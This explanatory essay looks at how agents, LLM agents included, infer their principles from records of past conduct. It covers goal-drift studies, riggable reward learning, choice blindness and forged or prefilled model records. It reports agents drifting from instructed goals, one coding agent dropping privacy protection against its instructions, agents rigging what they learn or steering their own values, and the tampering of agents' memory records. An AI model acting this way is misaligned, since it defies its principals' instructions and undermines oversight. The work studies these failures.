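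Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. When the second model's advice was blanked out, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Gemma was also more confident when it could see its answer. With the answer hidden and no advice, its confidence about matched its accuracy, but with the answer visible it was overconfident by about 21 percentage points.

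The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer had come from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared: the answer changed in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. This weighs the evidence backwards, because another model's answer would be new information, whereas Gemma's own answer adds little to what it can work out again from the question. Gemma was counting its own judgment twice, like the assistant who treats copies of Monday's release as fresh evidence.

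Simple continuation does not easily explain this result, because the same answer had a different effect under a different label. A subtler form could still explain it. In ordinary text, people tend to stand by what they have just said and feel free to disagree with others, so a model that continues text plausibly might do the same.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was copying its earlier answer without using the question. They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answers, so it was clearly using the question. But Gemma could answer this question without relying on an earlier answer, so it may still copy when it is unsure.

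The idea that the model was defending its earlier answer fits the results less well. A model doing that should have given criticism too little weight, but Gemma gave it too much. When advice contradicted an answer that was hidden from Gemma, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as probability theory warranted. When the answer was visible, its confidence still moved about twice as far as warranted, even after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing the answer.

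### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Agents take long series of actions, which might gradually displace their original goal. *Goal drift* is an agent's departure over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced this sense of the term and a test for goal drift. Some later writers use the term more narrowly, as in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where it means that a temporary subgoal has come to dominate the overall task.

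In the test, a model manages a simulated investment fund over a series of trading quarters. Its instructions tell it either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and no company serves both goals. The researchers compare the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, $\phi_e$, with the share in an undisturbed run, $\phi_b$:

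$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$.

An agent that invests 80 per cent of its budget correctly when undisturbed and 60 per cent in the test scores 0.2.

In one version, the agent received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal, but no order to change. All four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and ignore the other removed most of the drift.

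A harder version instructed the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to reducing emissions later, and to switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. Agents were more likely to keep the profitable shares they already held than to buy new ones that conflicted with the emissions goal.

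Arike and colleagues tried to find the cause of the drift by changing the first phase. When they replaced it with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's responses with random text, drift increased with the number of responses. An agent can't infer a goal from random text or find anything in it to defend, so the remaining explanation is that it continues the pattern of its earlier responses. But an agent that continues random text makes no investments, which also counts as drift. The test therefore shows that these models can get stuck in a pattern, but not that this is why they kept pursuing profit. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

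The agents were also asked to state their goals at the end of the hardest version. GPT-4o mini usually named something close to profit, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini may have inferred a new goal from its own trades. It could also have been repeating the emails, which argued for profit, or continuing the pattern of its trades in its answer.

### Inheriting another model's drift

Newer models resisted the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on five of them, including two that were tested both with and without extended reasoning before each action. When the models were instructed to maximize profit and pressured for 30 quarters to cut emissions, all of them showed almost no drift.

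The researchers then gave the new models a record of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asked them to manage the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently did so.

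The new models had not made these trades, so the result need not involve justifying their own past actions. They may have been continuing a pattern, but they may also have made a reasonable inference from it. A manager who takes over a fund that has been buying low-emission shares for years might conclude that its owners want this, whatever the written instructions say. Some of the drift also came from confusion about the task. The score depended on all the shares the fund held, so an agent had to sell those it had inherited. GPT-5 mini returned fully to the profit goal only when its instructions explicitly included those shares in the budget.

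Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still drifted much. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund.

### Fifteen steps towards the opposite goal

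Menon and colleagues suspected that a model's own past would influence it more than another model's past would, because earlier research had found that models can recognize and favour their own writing. In their *goal-reversal test*, a model first pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in its original instructions to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change, and ran the model for another ten quarters. They counted it as having switched goals if its average drift from the profit goal over those ten quarters was above 0.8.

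The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably and immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned first, but its standard version consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B. The researchers couldn't tell whether these two had failed to notice the new instructions or had noticed them and followed the record instead.

The test also doesn't show that the record held the models back. The emails always pushed a model away from its current goal, so after the goal changed they pushed it toward profit, the same direction as its past trades. And since no model took over another's 15 quarters in this test, the results can't show whether it mattered that the trades were its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives some reason to doubt that it did, because its standard version continued GPT-4o mini's drift in another test but easily abandoned its own past in this one, although the two tests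 differed in length and in other ways.

Researchers could make the test more informative by giving a model identical trades labelled either as its own or as a predecessor's. They could then ask it to choose the fund's new office, a decision with no trading pattern to continue. If it picked the cheapest building over the one with the lowest emissions, it would probably have inferred a goal from the trades. They could also show it good evidence that the trades were a mistake and check whether it made more excuses for them when they were labelled as its own.

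Developers have since released successors to the models in all of these studies. GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure that barely affected later models, so the failure rates may be a poor guide to current agents.

### Drift that goes against the record

Some agents drift away from their earlier behaviour. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a standing instruction to favour one value over another. The code contained comments supporting the other value. When the instruction put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in all ten runs. When the instruction put security first, the agents rarely broke it, despite comments supporting efficiency.

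GPT-5 mini moved towards security, whereas if it had only been continuing its own pattern, each task on which it obeyed would have made it more likely to obey on the next. The researchers interpret security as a value it already held from training, and that value acts like the outside standard added to Pólya's urn. The comments also influenced the model and accumulated from task to task, so the experiment doesn't show how far training alone would have moved it. Models don't always move towards caution, either. Under similar pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymizing personal data despite an instruction to protect privacy, and told the user that it was keeping the full records for machine learning.

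## Acting now to shape one's later principles

Most of the agents described so far decide each case as it comes, and their later principles are a side effect. An agent that knows how its inference rule works can also choose an act because of the principle it will lead to. The assistant might turn down a harmless request so that she doesn't become careless, or grant a doubtful one so that looser principles make her job easier next month. This foresight helps people resist temptation, but it also lets an agent steer itself towards values that are easy to satisfy.

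### One lapse as evidence of the next

Suppose the assistant has resolved to write to a document's owner before releasing the document. Writing the letter is tedious, so skipping it would give her 5 points of relief right away, while writing it would give her 8 points of benefit tomorrow.

The psychologist George Ainslie traces such temptations to the way people discount delayed rewards. In his account, the present value of a reward worth $A$ after a delay of $D$ days follows a hyperbola,

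$V = \dfrac{A}{1 + kD}$,

where $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$, the relief is worth 5 to her now and the benefit is worth 4, so she skips the letter. A week earlier, the same rewards were worth about 0.63 and 0.89, and she fully intended to write. Her preference reverses 16 hours before the moment of choice. If she discounted by a constant percentage per day, it would never reverse, because both values would grow in the same proportion as they came closer.

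Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, suggests that a person's view from last week should count for more than the one she holds while tempted, because the period of temptation is an unrepresentative sample of her opinions. It is short, and she prefers the larger reward both before it and afterwards, when she regrets having taken the smaller one.

According to Ainslie, people resist temptation by adopting *personal rules*, such as "I always write to the owner", which make each choice a sign of how they will choose next time. Suppose the assistant faces the same choice every day from Monday to Friday. On Monday, she values five days of skipping at 11.4 points and five days of writing at 11.6, so she would write if she had to choose for the whole week at once. But she can choose each day separately, and she values skipping on Monday and writing for the rest of the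 week at 12.6, which is why people so often resolve to start tomorrow.

The rule therefore has force only if she believes that a lapse today makes later lapses likely. Suppose she will write all week if she writes today. Writing today is then worthwhile only if a lapse would make her at least 85 per cent likely to skip the other four days too. The lapse changes only what she can expect of herself, whereas a legal precedent changes what is permitted.

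*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that supports this account. Each participant preferred a smaller payment now to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both payments were delayed by a further ten days. The experimenters then explained that the same choice would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals, and that participants could choose differently each time. That alone led 33 per cent to wait for the larger payment. This rose to 46 per cent when the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, though the increase was not statistically significant. When participants had to make a single choice for all five occasions, 84 per cent waited. The higher figure for the single choice suggests that many people who would be patient over a whole series still make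 an exception for today if they can.

### How a principle ties acts together

A lapse on Monday predicts one on Tuesday only if the two days are connected. Nozick argues that principles connect separate acts by placing them under a general heading, so that people view or treat them alike. He compares this to drawing a line through data. Four points on a straight line support the prediction that a fifth will lie on it, and past decisions that fit a plausible principle likewise support a new decision that fits it. Accidental patterns give no such support. Even if every coin in someone's pocket is a dime, that is no reason to think another coin there would have been a dime.

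This limits the excuses available to the assistant. A judge may always be able to find a difference between the new case and an unwelcome precedent, but Nozick points out that the difference at best allows the new decision without supporting it. To support it, the judge needs another plausible principle that explains why the difference matters and also fits most of the old cases, and such principles are hard to produce on demand. The assistant can easily notice that today is Monday, but she would not have adopted "write to owners except on Mondays" as a principle for its own sake.

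An observer can use someone's principles to predict her behaviour, but Nozick says that for the person herself they mainly help bring that behaviour about. Holding a principle makes an act that breaks it worse for her than the same act would otherwise be. She can therefore begin projects that will be worthwhile only if she keeps going.

Adopting a principle purely for these benefits is harder. Nozick would not be much reassured by someone who held a principle only because it reassured others, and would rather deal with someone who thought it was correct. The same doubt arises within one person. If the assistant remembers that she adopted her rule only for its benefits, she may drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

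### Protecting one's opinion of oneself

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people infer their own willpower from what they did because they remember their acts better than the feelings behind them. Someone may recall giving up but not how strong the temptation was. People therefore act partly to protect their *self-reputation*, the opinion they will later have of their own willpower.

Suppose that on each of two days, the assistant can either do some easy filing, worth 4 points, or start on a backlog of letters to owners. If she starts on the letters, that afternoon she can either finish them or give up halfway. Finishing is worth 10 points, a benefit of 15 minus 5 for discomfort. Giving up is worth 6.

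Temptation distorts these values at the moment of choice. In the morning, the pleasure of filing counts as 8, double its true value. In the afternoon, the discomfort counts as 5 if she is strong-willed and as 10 if she is weak-willed. She finds out which she is only when the discomfort begins, and by the next morning she can't remember how bad it felt.

On the second day, she has no later opinion to protect. A strong-willed assistant would finish. A weak-willed one would give up, because finishing feels like 5 points and giving up is worth 6. In the morning she therefore starts on the letters only if her probability $p$ of being strong-willed satisfies

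$10p + 6(1-p) \geq 8$,

which means that $p$ must be at least one half.

Suppose she is weak-willed but began the first day 60 per cent confident that she was strong. If she gives up that afternoon, she will remember it, conclude that she is weak and spend the next day filing, for a total of $6 + 4 = 10$. If she finishes, she has no reason to think less of herself, so she will start on the letters again the next day and then give up. Finishing feels like 5 on the first day and leads to 6 on the next, a total of 11, so she finishes. Measured without the distortion, her two days are worth 16 points, compared with 10 if she had given up on the first day.

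This depends on her remembering lapses but forgetting how the discomfort felt. Finishing is worthwhile for her only if the chance of remembering a lapse is above one half. But if she also remembered the discomfort, she would know she was weak-willed whether or not she finished, so finishing would protect nothing. For this purpose, a record of acts alone works better than one that includes the feelings behind them.

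An act is also weaker evidence when people perform it to prove something. If she starts with 60 per cent confidence, both kinds of assistant finish, so finishing leaves her confidence unchanged. If she starts at 25 per cent, she needs finishing to raise her confidence to one half, but it would stay at 25 per cent if weak-willed assistants always finished. In the model's equilibrium, where behaviour and its interpretation are consistent, a weak-willed assistant finishes only a third of the time. Finishing then raises her confidence to $0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac13) = 0.5$.

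Supervision removes this evidence. If a manager makes her finish on the first day, she learns nothing about her willpower, and at 25 per cent she goes back to filing as soon as the manager leaves. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that strict parents can hold back their children's self-control in this way.

Keeping a journal can help by making lapses harder to forget. In an extension of the model, the assistant writes an entry when she finishes and treats a blank page as a sign that she gave up. The journal works only if honest entries take little effort and convincing false ones take too much effort to be worth writing.

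### When a rule becomes compulsive

Suppose that on one day in five the assistant has a migraine, which doubles the discomfort to 10. Finishing is worth only 5 on those days, even by her calm judgment, so she does better to stop and take the 6. Suppose also that temptation now triples the discomfort for a weak-willed assistant, who therefore always gives up. A strong-willed one can expect $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2$ points from starting the letters on the second day. To start that morning, the assistant needs to be at least 62.5 per cent confident that she is strong-willed.

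Suppose she is strong-willed, is 70 per cent confident of it, and gets a migraine on the first day. If she accepts that anyone would stop with a migraine, she learns nothing about herself by stopping. She stops, remains at 70 per cent and gets $6 + 9.2 = 15.2$ over the two days. If she would treat stopping as proof of weakness, stopping would deter her from doing the letters the next day, for a total of $6 + 4 = 10$. She therefore finishes and gets $5 + 9.2 = 14.2$. Her harsh interpretation is then correct, because only weak-willed assistants stop, but she loses a point by it and gains nothing.

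The forgiving interpretation isn't always available. If she is less than 62.5 per cent confident, she has to finish to prove herself, since otherwise she wouldn't start on the letters tomorrow. The interpretation also requires that she can tell later whether she really had a migraine. If she could have invented it, stopping looks suspicious, and she needs to be about 89 per cent confident before she can safely stop.

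Bénabou and Tirole call this behaviour compulsive and use it to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. Such people may seem to care too much about the future but are in fact afraid of being weak. Some indirect evidence suggests that people expect to be too strict with themselves. In one experiment, about a quarter of those offered a choice of lottery prizes preferred a luxury such as a massage to cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would have spent the cash on something like rent. The experiment doesn't show that self-reputation was the reason for their choice, and Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether it makes people keep their personal rules.

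In all these examples, the assistant influences what she will believe about her willpower, but the letters are worth 15 points whatever she concludes. An agent that infers its values from its conduct can also change how it scores the results.

### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Its main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, whose answer decides the career. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, because banking is the easier goal to achieve.

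A learning process here is a rule that assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each reward function $R$, given the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. Write $e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$ for the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from every earlier point $h_m$ in the history, the expected average

$\displaystyle\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h)$

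is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can shift the expected result of its learning by its choice of policy.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. Its probabilities are then ordinary estimates of those facts,

$P(R \mid h) = \displaystyle\sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$,

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

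Whether the child's learning is riggable depends on what the child knows about the parents. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child still influences it, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the parents disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

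Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point under either goal. A future banker would get 9 points after asking her and 10 after asking the father. A future doctor would get 0 after asking her and 1 after asking him. Asking the mother is worse under both goals, but a child who maximizes the score under whatever goal results will still ask her. Her answer leads to the banker's goal and a score of $10 - 1 = 9$, while the father's leads to the doctor's goal and a score of 1.

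Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent whose learning process is unriggable never makes a sacrifice like this, in which it is certain to do worse by every goal it might learn. If the process is riggable, the goals can be relabelled so that the agent does make such a sacrifice.

Riggable learning can also lead an agent to avoid learning. The researchers trained a simulated agent on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. Reaching the money earned 10 under the banker's goal, and reaching the stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor's. Until it had asked a parent, the agent gave each goal a probability of one half. In one test, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The agent learned to go straight for the money without asking either parent, for a nominal value of $\tfrac12 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$.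 Its true reward, under the doctor's goal, was $-0.1$. Going straight for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

Unriggable learning isn't always safe either. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the opposite goal. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

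### When conduct is the only evidence

Unlike the child, who learns from what the parents say, an agent in the pure loop learns from what it does. Suppose its learned values depend on its actions alone, so that $e(h) = f(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A policy of performing a particular sequence of actions whatever happens then leads with certainty to the values $f(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. If the process is unriggable, every policy must lead to the same expected values, so $f$ must be the same for every sequence. The agent therefore learns nothing from its conduct that could affect its choices.

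Storing the circumstances of each choice doesn't solve this. Once the assistant has read a request, unriggability requires her expected values to be the same whether she releases the document or refuses. They can change in response to later events, such as a complaint from the owner, but her decision itself must not change them.

The assistant wasn't trying to steer her principles when she released the budget sheet on Monday, but the release still raised her confidence in the project principle from 50 to 75 per cent. Refusing would have lowered it to 12.5 per cent. Beforehand, she had a 60 per cent chance of releasing the sheet, so her expected confidence was $0.6 \times 75 + 0.4 \times 12.5 = 50$ per cent. As long as her acts come from values she already has, she can't expect them to shift her confidence in either direction. But if she picks the act for its effect, she can choose whether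 her confidence rises to 75 per cent or falls to 12.5.

On the evidential reading, she can guard against this by discounting any release she staged to influence her later principles. She would have staged it whichever principle she really held, so it is no evidence for either, just like her copies of Monday's decision. She can discount it only if she later knows why she acted, which people in Bénabou and Tirole's model forget. On the constitutive reading, there is no error to correct, and a staged release counts as much as any other unless the inference rule excludes it.

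### Three ways to treat the effect

Suppose the assistant currently holds the owner principle, and her inference rule will replace it with the project principle if she releases today's document. Ten more requests will follow. The owner principle assigns 1 point to each of the ten if she handles it by the owner principle and 0 if she handles it by the project principle. The project principle assigns 3 points to every release, because releases are easy. Today's document is harmless, so even the owner principle assigns 1 point to releasing it and 0 to refusing.

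If she ignores the effect on her later principles, she releases the document, because releasing it scores 1 point today and refusing scores 0. If she protects her present principles, she refuses, because giving up 1 point today secures 10 later. If she maximizes her score under whichever principles she will end up with, she releases it, because eleven releases are worth 33 by the project principle, while refusing today leads to only 10 by the owner principle.

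Writing $R_0$ for her present values, the protective assistant chooses a policy to maximize

$\displaystyle\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,R_0(h)$,

while the one who looks to her final principles maximizes

$\displaystyle\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h)$.

Armstrong and colleagues use the second formula, which explains the child's visit to the mother. It also depends on how the scores under different principles compare, which the assistant's conduct doesn't establish. If the owner principle gave 4 points for each request instead of 1, refusing would lead to 40 points and releasing would still lead to 33, so she would refuse.

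If today's document were slightly sensitive, so that releasing it lost a point under the owner principle, an assistant who ignored the effect on her later principles would also refuse. Only the assistant who maximizes by her final principles would still release it. Ignoring the effect prevents an assistant from deliberately steering her own principles, but they can still drift. A colleague who understands her inference rule can also steer them by sending the harmless requests first.

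Protecting her present principles prevents both, but it also preserves their errors. If she holds the owner principle only because of an early slip, she will guard it as carefully as a well-founded one and avoid any choice that might show her it is mistaken. This makes little sense on the evidential reading, where her present principles are only an estimate and she should want better evidence.

Maximizing by her final principles is reasonable if the learning is uninfluenceable, because the goal is then a fact she can't change, and she is only trying to achieve it as well as she can, whatever it turns out to be. This approach goes wrong when her own acts decide which goal she ends up with.

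### Putting the goal out of reach

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize the reward function that will be written in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to the reward function that would have been written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

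In general, the designer picks a default policy $\bar\pi$, and the agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy:

$P(R \mid \mu) = \displaystyle\sum_h P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$.

In the grid experiments, the default was to walk to the mother, so the true goal was whatever she would say. The table compares the standard agent with one that used this counterfactual method.

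| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent, nominal value | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it already knew, because only hearing it would change its goal. In the third case, it asked the father because he was nearer. The counterfactual agent avoided both mistakes. But the mother's answer counts as the truth in these results because the researchers made asking her the default. If they had made asking the father the default, the counterfactual agent would have pursued a different goal whenever the parents disagreed.

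The choice of default matters even more for an agent that learns from its own conduct. Suppose the assistant's default is to write to the owner about every request. If her inference rule uses only her own acts, whoever chose the default has completely determined her principles. If the rule also uses owners' replies, she can learn something from them, but she has to estimate the replies to letters she never sent. In either case, she no longer learns from her actual choices.

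The method also makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The paper also describes an algebraic adjustment that makes a process unriggable by adding compensating rewards, but this can give the agent strange goals, such as one and a half times one goal minus half of the other.

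A simpler measure is to close the record on a fixed date. If only the assistant's decisions up to Monday count, her principles on every later day are $P_t = I(R_{\text{Monday}})$. Nothing she does after Monday can change them, so she then has no reason to stage anything. This works only if she didn't know about the deadline beforehand or didn't care about its effect, since otherwise she would have staged the decisions that count.

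Closing the record makes any early accident permanent and stops her from learning from new kinds of request. Under the reason model, her decisions on Friday and Monday settled three of the nine contested kinds, and the other six would never be settled. She would have to decide each such request by some other standard, and her answer would not bind her the next time. If she also judged her willpower only by the closed record, she would lose the protection of her personal rules, because skipping a letter on Tuesday would no longer count against her on Wednesday.

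## Tampering with the record of past conduct

*Tampering* means changing the record, its retrieval or the inference rule in a way that produces different working principles. It needn't be malicious or even deliberate. If the record closed on Monday, the assistant couldn't steer her principles by what she does on Tuesday, but someone could still edit Monday's entry.

### What changes and who changes it

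An outsider or the agent itself can tamper with the entries, the selection of entries the agent keeps, what it retrieves, or the rule it applies to them. The same changes can also happen by accident. The table gives examples for the office assistant.

| What changes | An outsider does it | The agent does it | It happens by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | A colleague adds a release that never happened | She rewrites an old reason to suit today's request | The software files a refusal as a release |
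| Selection | The colleague deletes her refusals | She keeps only the decisions she is proud of | The disk fills up and loses the oldest entries |
| Retrieval | The colleague moves her refusals to a folder she never opens | She stops searching once she finds a release | The search misses a fifth of the relevant entries |
| Inference rule | A developer makes the program ignore refusals | She decides that hurried decisions don't count | A new version of the model interprets the same entries differently |

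*Selective forgetting* can make a record misleading even if every entry left in it is true. Suppose the assistant has decided three requests like Monday's, each afresh, and released two documents and refused one. Each release favours the project principle by 3 to 1, and the refusal favours the owner principle by 7 to 1. Starting from even odds, she should be 56 per cent confident in the project principle. If she deletes the refusal because she is ashamed of having been unhelpful, the same calculation gives 90 per cent.

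### Discovering a forgery later

Suppose nobody ever asked for the budget sheet, and a colleague made up Monday's entry. The assistant believed the entry, and on each of the next four days she released a similar document because she thought she had done so before. A month later she found out that the entry was false.

On the evidential reading, the forgery misled her about her values, and she can correct the mistake. She discards Monday's entry and also stops counting the four later releases as evidence, because although they really happened, they only copied that entry. This returns her to even odds. She can then use other evidence, such as the unease she felt at the time or an old email in which she turned down a similar request. To make this correction, she needs to know which later decisions depended on the forgery.

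On the constitutive reading, the forgery changed her values rather than misleading her about them. When she discovers it, she already holds the project principle, which gives her no reason to remove an entry that supports it. An agent that protects its present principles would therefore leave the forgery in place. If her rule excludes entries she knows to be false, she deletes this one and her values may change again, but that change wouldn't count as recovering her old values. The four genuine releases stay in the record, so the rule may still return the project principle.

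A defender of the constitutive reading could reply that an agent's values depend on what it really did, whatever its files contain. The assistant could then object that the forgery misrepresents her conduct. This amendment is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every case in the table. She did make the four later releases, so she can't object to them on that ground, and changing the inference rule doesn't misrepresent anything she did.

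A forgery can also affect the reasons an agent gives for genuine decisions. In the reason model, Thursday's refusal stopped the assistant from releasing the salary file on urgency alone. Suppose that entry was forged, and because of it she wrote "urgent and on the project" on Tuesday when she would otherwise have written "urgent". Deleting Thursday's entry doesn't change what she wrote on Tuesday. After the deletion, her record settles four of the nine contested kinds of request, instead of the six it would have settled without the forgery.

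### People who defend choices they didn't make

Psychologists have misled people about choices they had made only seconds earlier. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of these pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

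Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at once. They noticed at most 26 per cent when the count includes swaps where they said only afterwards that they had noticed something. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and Hall's group called the effect *choice blindness*.

Most participants explained the choice they hadn't made. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. This suggests that some of them still had information about their real choice.

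*Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that many people detect a swap without reporting it. Detection rates also vary with the task. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 40.5 per cent of 264 altered ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, by Wu (2026), 50 people compared answers written by AI systems and failed to report 91 per cent of the swaps. Forty per cent of these participants showed some awareness of the trick, but even those who later described it had missed most of their own swaps.

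Misleading people about what they chose can change what they prefer afterwards, at least briefly. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that people's preferences shifted towards faces they had falsely been shown as their choices, but the shift was gone a week later.

During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked voters about 12 issues that divided the left from the right. For 113 voters, the experimenter secretly replaced the answers with a set that favoured the other side, then asked for explanations. These participants corrected 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain. Even so, 92 per cent ended up with a total score that contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as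 their own. Participants' voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false score on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 1.7 millimetres among voters whose answers were not altered.

Ten per cent switched sides and another 19 per cent became undecided. The often-quoted figure of 48 per cent willing to consider switching also includes people who were undecided throughout. About half of those the false score did not influence said they had ignored it because of their ideology or their past votes. They corrected a forged record with other evidence about themselves, some of it from an older part of the same record.

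Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, but did not find the effect on voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't detected the change. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. The researchers think participants interpreted their survey answers as behaviour and inferred the reasons behind it, much as Bem's theory predicts.

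In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last. They moved two of each participant's answers to the opposite side of the scale, then asked half of the participants to confirm the altered answers and the other half to confirm and explain them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. A week later, attitudes in both groups were still shifted towards the false answers, and considerably more so among people who had explained them. The first experiment had 140 participants, and the pattern held in a second with 232.

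The extra shift among people who gave explanations may be self-persuasion, since they had to think of arguments for the other side. But people who had only confirmed an answer also shifted, and they had much less opportunity to persuade themselves. Their shift is some of the better evidence that people infer attitudes from what they believe they have done. The researchers revealed the trick only after the last questionnaire, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new attitudes would have lasted once people knew about it. The face preferences that Nakamura and Kawabata created did last after people learned they had been tricked.

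### Putting words in a model's mouth

Developers can write part of a language model's side of a conversation for it, a practice called *prefilling*. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind and prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. When Lindsey then asked whether they had meant to say that, the models usually replied that it was an accident.

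Lindsey then added the pattern associated with "bread" to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, from before the forced answer. The model now claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect, so the model was apparently checking the word against its own earlier activity. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that such introspection is highly unreliable.

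Within a single conversation, some models have a record besides the text, their earlier activations, and can use it to disown words they didn't produce. But Lindsey forged that record, and the model then defended a choice it hadn't made. An agent that reads last week's notes from a file has only the notes, because the activations from that session are gone.

Models can also disagree with a forged record because training gave them preferences that don't depend on it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found trivial questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They then planted text in which the model favoured the other option. Asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9 to 35 per cent of the planted passages, depending on where they appeared, and none of its own.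 When the researchers planted a complete earlier answer, in 28 per cent of cases the model returned to its usual preference without recognizing the forgery, which it could not have done if that preference came only from the record.

However, recognition is a poor basis for cleaning up a record. Models almost never objected to planted text unless someone asked. Some relied on superficial clues, such as leftover formatting. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. An agent that deleted everything it didn't recognize might therefore delete records of its failures.

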